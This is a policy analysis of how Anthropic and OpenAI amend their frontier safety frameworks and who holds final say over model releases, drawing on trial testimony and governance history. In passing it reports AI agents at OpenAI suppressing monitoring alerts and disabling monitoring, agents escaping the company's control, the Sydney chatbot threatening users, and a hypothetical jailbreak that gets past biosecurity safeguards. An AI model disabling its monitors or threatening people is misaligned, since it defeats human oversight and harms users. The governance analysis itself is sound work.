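Anthropic described its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), this meant that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

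Since Version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter requirements are in the second group, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet them alone.

Two narrower promises to delay remain in an appendix. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and it needs to catch up with their standards. Neither promise covers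 a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when the old pledge would have mattered most. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic has also revised the threshold for highly capable models twice since February. In July 2026 it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but total progress stayed level because something else had slowed down. This fits Anthropic's aim for the threshold, which is to capture runaway acceleration, but it still means that a model could transform AI research without activating either promise to delay.

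The old policy was becoming harder to comply with when Anthropic replaced it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If a model crossed it, the old policy required Anthropic to set out the dangers of a misaligned model and show how it had dealt with them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it didn't rewrite the policy to avoid that work.

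Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, later said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Critics can take his account as evidence that Anthropic abandoned the promise once it began to constrain the company. But it is also a serious argument against the promise, since a rule that tempts a company to misread its own tests could leave everyone worse informed.

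Anthropic's new policy rules out less, but in exchange it requires the company to publish Risk Reports on its models, have outside experts review some of them, and commission a compliance review about once a year. Outsiders should learn more about Anthropic's models than they did under the old policy.

### What OpenAI has changed since August 2026

OpenAI changed its practices before it changed its framework. On 18 August, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The promise followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. The Next Web, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and other outlets called this a rewrite.

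By then OpenAI had already isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its internal networks. It had also begun to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

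On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also monitored every internal deployment that used tools.

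None of these posts announces a new version of the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of Version 2, which is dated 15 April 2025 and still appears to be in force in December 2026. If so, OpenAI hasn't yet made the clarification it promised in February, during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The practice OpenAI describes is therefore stricter than its framework in several respects, which is better than being laxer. But its newest rules are spread across blog posts, which have no amendment procedure. OpenAI could drop the 30-minute rule without issuing a new version of any document or recording the change in a changelog. It intends to involve outside organisations as its approach develops, but has given no date for a new framework.

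### Should one company promise to pause alone?

Companies defend amendments partly by arguing that the early rules were guesses. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that the ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't justify them. OpenAI found in 2026 that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and keeping to the framework's April 2025 text for consistency would not have made anyone safer.

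The harder argument is against pausing alone. Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to build safeguards and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would fall behind and be unable to do safety research on the best models, and total risk could rise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

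This could be true, but Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of a forecast. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix make part of each company's duty depend on what its rivals do, so when one company weakens its commitments, another can use that as a reason to weaken its own. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors who pay for training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce returns.

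In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode included the lost pledge in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices it had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biology requests. His examples are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make such sacrifices, but they don't show outsiders when it will do so next, which the pledge was meant to establish.

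Both companies have since slowed down without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

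So a leading company can survive stopping alone for some weeks, which weakens the case for promising nothing. It is less clear whether it could survive a year's pause, and an unmet safety requirement might well take that long to fix. Gallagher and Anthropic largely agree that outside bodies should hold all frontier developers to the same standards, but they disagree about what a company owes the public until that happens. A limited promise, such as a pause of up to three months whatever competitors do, would answer much of Anthropic's objection, but neither company has made one.

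### Telling learning from retreat

A company may amend a commitment because it has learned something or because the commitment has become burdensome, and the published amendment may look the same either way. Outsiders have a better chance of telling which if they can see exactly what changed and when. Anthropic documents this well, even for its lesser goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of a goal Anthropic set in February 2026, which was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks as well as its bug-bounty participants do. The page also shows the January 2027 target date and the date in October when Anthropic says it met the goal.

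The company also needs to publish its reasons. Most usefully, it could also say whether any model it has or is about to release would fail the old rule. Anthropic came close to this in October 2024 when it listed its own lapses, but it didn't do so for the security standard in May 2025.

Advance notice would make it harder to amend a rule just before a launch. With a 30-day notice period, the old wording of Anthropic's security standard would still have applied on the day Claude Opus 4 came out. A company that discovers a new danger shouldn't have to wait a month to tighten its rules, so the delay should apply only to changes that loosen them. Some amendments loosen one rule and tighten another. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and set a minimum of 200 employees instead. In the same version it required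 itself to disclose when it redacts the public report. A company should have to give notice of the whole amendment in such cases, because otherwise it could describe almost anything as a tightening.

Finally, someone other than the executives who benefit from a launch should have to approve the change. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and reject the company's choice of reviewer. But the Trust cannot veto changes to the policy that gives it these powers, and the board could remove the powers after consulting the Trust.

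## Who has the final say over a release, and can anyone stop them?

Companies amend their frameworks a few times a year at most but decide on releases much more often. Several people and bodies inside a company can object to a release, but their powers differ greatly.

The executive can go ahead with a release even if an adviser calls it unsafe. If staff have a right of appeal, they can take a rejected objection to the board, which then decides. Someone with a veto can stop a release. If the company requires a person's signature, the model can't be released until they sign, so they can stop it by doing nothing.

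A veto and a required signature work differently when the person holding the power is busy, badly informed or reluctant to start a fight. Someone with a veto has to find out about the problem and act before the launch, whereas if the company needs that person's signature, executives have to make their case before they can launch.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes its procedure. Staff run automated tests on a model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can first ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model is over the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which must assess the remaining risk.

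The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can decide without hearing from the group, because OpenAI specifies that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

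The Safety Advisory Group mostly gives advice, but it makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That could matter if executives would rather treat a powerful new model as a minor update. But the leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. The framework doesn't name them, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out when Version 2 appeared.

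The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations, also requires the company to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. The risks covered include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is much higher, at thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation informs the justification, but the company can justify a release that the group opposed.

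The board can reverse the executives' decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports from the executives. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The committee's powers no longer depend only on OpenAI's own policy. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission, and signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on the terms. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It lists among them the Foundation's "approval rights" over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a release.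 Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor cited by KPBS (2025), also described a right to halt releases.

The phrase "approval rights" suggests that a release must wait for the committee's approval, while a power to halt suggests that the committee must step in to stop it. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require a launch to wait for the committee, so it is safer to think of the power as a veto. OpenAI still can't remove that power simply by revising its framework.

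The restructuring also requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But this duty applies to directors, and the executive whom the chief executive designates to decide on a release does not have to be a director.

The committee is partly independent of the company's management. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the corporation's board within a year. Other directors may sit on both boards and so oversee decisions they helped make. Obsolete reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, has left the committee. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation has since added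 Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both could probably follow a technical dispute without needing an executive to explain it.

Models now also need a safety review before internal use, but OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is weaker than the framework's procedure for releases, under which the group reviews every covered deployment.

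Under the framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt its further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The executives whose project would stop still decide whether the company has met that condition, unless the board reverses them. When OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in September 2026, it described stronger safeguards in the same announcement, which may be enough to satisfy the rule.

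### How Anthropic decides

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether to release a model, after staff sent them a report on its capabilities or safeguards. If they chose to release it, they first had to send their decision, the report and any feedback from inside and outside the company to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but it doesn't mention anyone else taking over the decision in its summary of the rewrite or in its notes on the three versions that followed.

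The policy therefore required the officer's approval, at least until the rewrite. A chief executive who went ahead without it would have broken the policy, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can reject his advisers' recommendation without breaking OpenAI's policy. However, the officer is also part of management. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief scientist. A founder has the standing to refuse the chief executive, but also has a personal interest in the company's success.

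In most cases, the board and the Trust don't have to approve a release. GovAI describes an exception in Version 3.0: both must approve if the decision rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger that Anthropic's model would add to what competitors' models already create.

The Trust therefore has a say when the company is most tempted to argue that other companies are already doing the same. OpenAI's clause on lowering its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release doesn't require board approval.

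Anthropic also has to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Demanding one doesn't in itself delay a release, but a critical review might persuade the directors the Trust appointed to intervene. In the Risk Report, Anthropic must publish its reasons for continuing, but it can go ahead even if it says there that the industry as a whole is creating unacceptable risk.

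### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a danger threshold only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had judged the safety case adequate. The framework named several internal councils that might make this judgment. On paper, their role is more than advisory, because the release requires a council's approval. But the councils are internal, so their independence depends on who sits on them and who can replace them.

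Meta's framework from the same month gave the decision to a leadership team, which could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release after reviewers had assessed the remaining risk. In August 2025 xAI said it intended to designate an owner responsible for reducing each major risk. This makes clear who is accountable for a risk, but doesn't by itself give that person the power to stop a launch.

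The procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic are detailed enough to compare in a table.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, in a written report (policy until February 2026) |
| Who decides | Chief executive or his designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together (policy until February 2026) |
| Whose approval a release also needs | Nobody's, under the Preparedness Framework | Board and Trust, if the decision rests partly on marginal risk (Version 3.0) |
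| Who can reverse the decision | The board, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board, through its general authority over executives |
| Is a disagreement recorded? | Yes, the group's decision and reasoning go into an internal record | Internal feedback went to the board and the Trust (policy until February 2026) |
| What the public sees | The company's reasons for releasing the model, with no duty to mention the group's dissent | The company's reasons, in the Risk Report |

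### One objection at two companies

Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Tuesday. On the Friday before, its biosecurity team finds a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards one time in twenty. A fix would take three weeks, and a competitor is due to launch the following week.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group agrees with the team and recommends either waiting or releasing the model only to vetted customers. The chief executive decides that one in twenty is tolerable because the company can monitor users and ban those who misuse the model. Staff write up the justification, and the model goes out on Tuesday unless the Safety and Security Committee hears about the dispute over the weekend and halts the release. OpenAI has to explain in the system card why it released the model, but it doesn't have to disclose that its own advisers were against the release.

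If Anthropic's biosecurity team objects to a release that the chief executive supports, the two-signature procedure leaves the decision to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If he agrees with the team and doesn't sign, the company can't release the model until he changes his mind or it replaces him or changes the policy. If he signs, the release can go ahead despite the team's objection. The board and the Trust would receive the objection along with the decision, but they would have to act quickly to make any difference.

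Suppose Anthropic's executives justify the release by arguing that the competitor's model will be just as easy to misuse. Because that is an argument about marginal risk, they need the approval of both the board and the Trust. If the trustees haven't answered by Tuesday morning, the launch has to wait, whereas OpenAI's launch would go ahead without an answer from its committee.

Outsiders can't tell from formal powers alone how much influence someone has over a release. Advisers whose advice the chief executive always follows have more influence than an officer whose approval is required but who always gives it. The frameworks don't show these habits, which can change when the chief executive is replaced.

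### Why leave the decision to executives?

One argument for giving the chief executive the final say is that a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible. If several people can block a release, each can blame the others when the company waits too long or releases something dangerous. A chief executive who alone accepts the remaining risk can't plausibly say that the safety team made the decision.

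Executives also have to consider consequences of delay that don't fall on safety staff. A delay can lose customers and the revenue that funds more safety research. It can also leave people less safe, since a model that finds software flaws can help people fix them. A safety officer will get much of the blame for a disaster but hardly any for a useful product that arrives six months late, so even a conscientious officer with an unlimited veto would probably block releases too often.

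A veto could also bias the evidence. If a finding by the biosecurity team automatically stops a launch, everyone with a stake in the launch has a reason to pressure the team. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic under its old pledge to pause. Advisers can report bad news more freely if someone else decides how to respond.

These are good reasons not to give the safety team an unlimited veto, but they don't show that executives should decide alone. Safety staff don't bear the losses from a delay, but executives wouldn't bear most of the harm from a disaster either. Their company earns the revenue from an early release, while a biological attack or a large cyberattack would mostly hurt people outside it. Holding executives accountable also requires someone who knows what they were told and can punish them for a bad decision. If the record of the advice stays inside the company,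 only the board can do this.

### Why executives shouldn't decide alone

The most obvious problem is commercial pressure. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has repeatedly put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and failed to comply with its own internal policies. A spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has yet to rule on the state's claims, but even if they are false, every company competing to develop AI has an incentive to put growth ahead of safety.

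Executives also control the jobs and budgets of the people who advise them. OpenAI's leadership decides each year who sits on the Safety Advisory Group and is responsible for funding the work that the framework requires. A member who opposes a launch can expect the executive he opposed to decide whether he stays, and this can affect what he says even if nobody threatens him. Executives can also reorganise a whole team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

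A board could correct for both problems if it knew about them in time, but directors usually meet only occasionally and hear about a dispute from the managers who won it. OpenAI's framework lets the Safety and Security Committee demand reports, but the committee has to know which ones to ask for. Sometimes the managers don't know about a problem either, so directors can't learn of it by asking them. The California complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

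### What happened before Challenger

The best-known case of managers overruling a safety objection is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned NASA that the rockets' rubber seals might fail in the cold. The company at first recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous shuttle flight. NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol asked to talk in private. A senior manager there told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

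NASA had asked for Thiokol's recommendation in writing, which was close to requiring a signature. This didn't help, because the manager who signed worked for a company that depended on NASA for business. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that the NASA officials with the final say over the launch didn't know the engineers had objected. A similar failure could occur at an AI company if its Responsible Scaling Officer cared more about the launch than the test results, or if its board never heard that anyone had disagreed.

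The commission recommended a safety office reporting directly to the head of NASA, and NASA created one. After the shuttle Columbia was destroyed in 2003, the investigating board found that the safety organisation still relied on the shuttle programme for much of its funding, and recommended that safety staff have their own resources. Reporting directly to the head of NASA was therefore not enough while safety staff depended on the programme they were checking for money.

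The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Thiokol's engineers were worried about a particular part, they had data from earlier flights, and waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm. AI safety staff may disagree about what a test result means, and fixing a problem may take months. A company can also withdraw a model after release, unless it has published the weights, whereas nobody could recall the shuttle after launch. People remember Challenger because the engineers were right, and there is no list of launches that went well after managers overruled a worried engineer. The case therefore shows how an objection can get lost, but not how often objections are correct.

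### Would the proposed remedies work?

Reformers usually propose an internal audit function, an independent risk officer and a board committee with its own staff. Borrowing from other industries is already common in this field. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and treated risk governance as one of the four things a framework should cover.

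Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company follows its own procedures. They report to a board committee instead of the managers they are checking, and ideally that committee also sets their pay and budget. At OpenAI, they could compare what the Safety Advisory Group recommended for the last ten releases with what the chief executive decided, rerun some of the tests, and check whether controls work in practice. In October 2026, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who only read the alerts could have missed this, so the job would require people who can attack the monitoring system themselves.

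Such an audit would make it much harder to bypass the required review quietly. The internal team that the White House Accord requires could do much of this work. But auditors usually review a decision after it is made, and they would find nothing wrong with the imagined release at OpenAI. The group gave its advice, the chief executive rejected it and staff recorded the reasons, all as the framework allows. An internal audit checks whether the company followed its framework, so it would not address the biosecurity team's complaint, which was about adequacy.

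An independent risk officer could intervene before the release. Large American banks must have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and whose pay is consistent with an objective assessment of risk. There is some evidence that reporting to the board helps. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher share returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008 than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Careful banks may be more likely to choose this structure, so the study doesn't prove that the reporting line caused the difference.

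A risk officer's job is also easier at a bank. Banks have long records of bad loans, and government examiners can inspect their books. An AI company's risk officer would often have to object on the basis of a test that nobody fully trusts. A bank's shareholders also lose money when its risks go wrong, so the study shows that these officers may protect the bank. An AI company needs someone to protect people who don't own it, even when taking the risk would be profitable. A rule requiring the position doesn't guarantee that anyone fills it. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and it failed the following March.

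Anthropic could get closer to this model by choosing a Responsible Scaling Officer who has no other executive role and whom only the board could dismiss. OpenAI would need a bigger change, because nobody below its board can block a release the chief executive wants.

Giving a board committee its own staff would address the information problem most directly. A handful of technical employees could receive the Capabilities Report on the same day as the Safety Advisory Group, sit in on its meetings and talk to the biosecurity team without a manager present. Some of this access already exists at OpenAI, where the restructuring gives the Foundation access to the corporation's employees, according to Delaware News. The committee could use its power to halt a release much more effectively if its own staff told it promptly that the group had objected. The staff would still need protection from executives,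 who could otherwise undermine their work by delaying access or offering them better-paid jobs.

Written safety cases, which OpenAI describes as structured arguments about risk backed by evidence, would make all these people's work easier. An auditor or a committee's staff could test each claim. They would have much less to check if the executives had only discussed the decision in a meeting.

None of these arrangements requires giving safety staff an unlimited veto. A company could let the chair of its safety group hold a release for ten working days unless the board's committee lifts the hold sooner. In the imagined release, this would delay the model past Tuesday and bring the dispute to people who don't run the company. An overcautious chair could delay the release by only two weeks, and Anthropic has already chosen to postpone a training run by six. OpenAI would have to delete its sentence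 about filibusters to adopt this rule.

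## When have executives overruled or bypassed safety staff?

In the best-documented disputes, a company gave users a model before the required review, rushed the tests, or refused its safety researchers computing power it had promised them. None of these disputes involved a chief executive releasing a model after the company's safety body had formally advised against it.

Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, and the strongest of it is recent. Elon Musk sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former executives and directors testified under oath about events the public knew of mostly from anonymous sources. The jury had to consider OpenAI's duties as a charity, so a verdict wouldn't settle whether a particular model got its safety review.

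### The Bing test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner at the time, built OpenAI's models into its own products. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. According to Microsoft's submission for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the board had to review any model that passed agreed capability thresholds before its "first release or downstream deployment", which would include use in a Microsoft product. Microsoft added that GPT-4 had gone through this process.

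Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought the company should "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

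Signs of such a test were public at the time. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported that Microsoft had apparently tested its Bing chatbot in India and Indonesia in November 2022, three months before announcing the product. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, later became notorious for threatening users, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns to control it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported similar problems during the November test. This was probably the deployment Campbell described, but complaints about a chatbot can't show which model it ran on or whether anyone had reviewed it.

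Campbell gave her account under oath and under her own name, which makes it better evidence than most in this field. TechCrunch doesn't report how she knew, who at Microsoft approved the test, or any reply from Microsoft. Someone may have deliberately bypassed the board, or a product team may not have realised that a limited test counted as a deployment.

It is also unclear whether a review in late 2022 would have stopped Sydney. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board of directors, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that its earlier reviews were less careful (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

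### What Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo

A year later, OpenAI's executives disagreed about whether another model needed the safety board's approval. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided it didn't. When asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that Kwon's account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board (Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

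Peters doesn't name the model. Lawyers' questions to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in an October 2025 deposition indicate that it was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a stronger allegation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side, then testified that, assuming Molo's facts were true, a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati is right, the model did get its review, contrary to Molo's allegation.

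*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports testimony by Tasha McCauley, another former director, that the dispute was about reviewing GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. The article seems to conflate the Bing test with the later argument over Turbo.

Several people have repeated the story, but they aren't all independent witnesses. Sutskever described the episode in a memo to the directors. In his deposition, he said he had got the information from Murati and had never asked Kwon about it. He also said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed this, though he had thought he knew at the time. McCauley received Sutskever's memo, so her account may also go back to Murati.

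Murati knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she wasn't necessarily present when they spoke to each other. Altman could also have misunderstood his lawyers. Murati has since founded a competitor to OpenAI, which gives her a reason to criticise it. But she wanted Altman to return after the board fired him, and she called her criticism of him "completely management related".

OpenAI responded publicly to the lawsuit as a whole, arguing that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman's lawyers called Molo's cross-examination of him "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. Murati at least testified under oath, and neither reply explains what the legal department had advised.

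### The board that fired the chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, led to the decision. The safety reviews were therefore only part of the case against him. TechCrunch describes the India deployment as one of the red flags.

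The directors mainly complained that they couldn't oversee the company because its chief executive controlled what they heard. Toner learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about not hearing of it in advance. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026), but her account of the launch matches Toner's. McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence in the information they received and so couldn't make informed decisions.

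The independent directors eventually went around Altman and asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo in an email that disappeared after they had read it. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Many of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

The dismissal lasted less than a week. Most employees, who were about to get a chance to sell some of their shares, sided with Altman. Microsoft also worked to bring him back. The directors gave in, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors hadn't followed a process people could trust. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, later said under oath that the board had rushed it because its members were inexperienced.

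Even some safety staff wanted Altman back. Campbell signed the letter calling for his return because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

The directors had more formal power than any safety officer, since they could remove the person who made the final decision on releases. They couldn't use it because the company couldn't function without its employees, and they had given those employees very little explanation. OpenAI's present Safety and Security Committee would ask much less of the staff if it delayed a launch by two weeks, so its decision would be less likely to be reversed. But it would still need to explain the delay quickly to people who might lose money from it.

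McCauley told the court that it was "very suboptimal" for one chief executive to make such decisions when the public good was at stake, and that the failures at OpenAI were a reason for stronger government regulation.

### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first major model OpenAI tested under its new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI squeezed the tests into a single week to meet the launch date its leaders had set, and it had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The Washington Post reported these details in July 2024, in an article the Sun Journal carried.

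Three people who knew about the tests, speaking anonymously because they feared retaliation, told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The Post doesn't quote any of them as saying that OpenAI skipped a required test or that the model was dangerous, and the testers had expected it to pass.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the company's side. He said he had realised by April that time would be short, and had agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team practised the tests for several weeks beforehand and scheduled human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety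 Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that it was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

The anonymous sourcing matters less here than usual because the company's representative confirmed the single week. The disagreement is about whether a week was long enough. The fallback plan was a good idea because it meant a bad result wouldn't force executives to choose between the launch date and the tests. But it would only have worked if the testers could find a problem in a week and the advisers had time to recognise it.

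Held's promise of more time may not have lasted long. In 2025, before OpenAI released its o3 model, Windows Central relayed a report that testers might have less than a week with it. One person quoted in the article called the rush "reckless" and attributed it to demand for the model. This evidence is second-hand and much weaker than the Post's account of GPT-4o.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

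A few days after the GPT-4o launch, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power for experiments). Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, had left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members elsewhere in the company.

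When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised to give it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Six people familiar with the team's work said it never got anything close to that (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's extra requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Murati, who insisted on a safety review in another of these cases, was among those who took part in the decisions.

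McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. All six sources were anonymous, but Leike made his complaint publicly. Five of the sources agreed with Leike that the shortage got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

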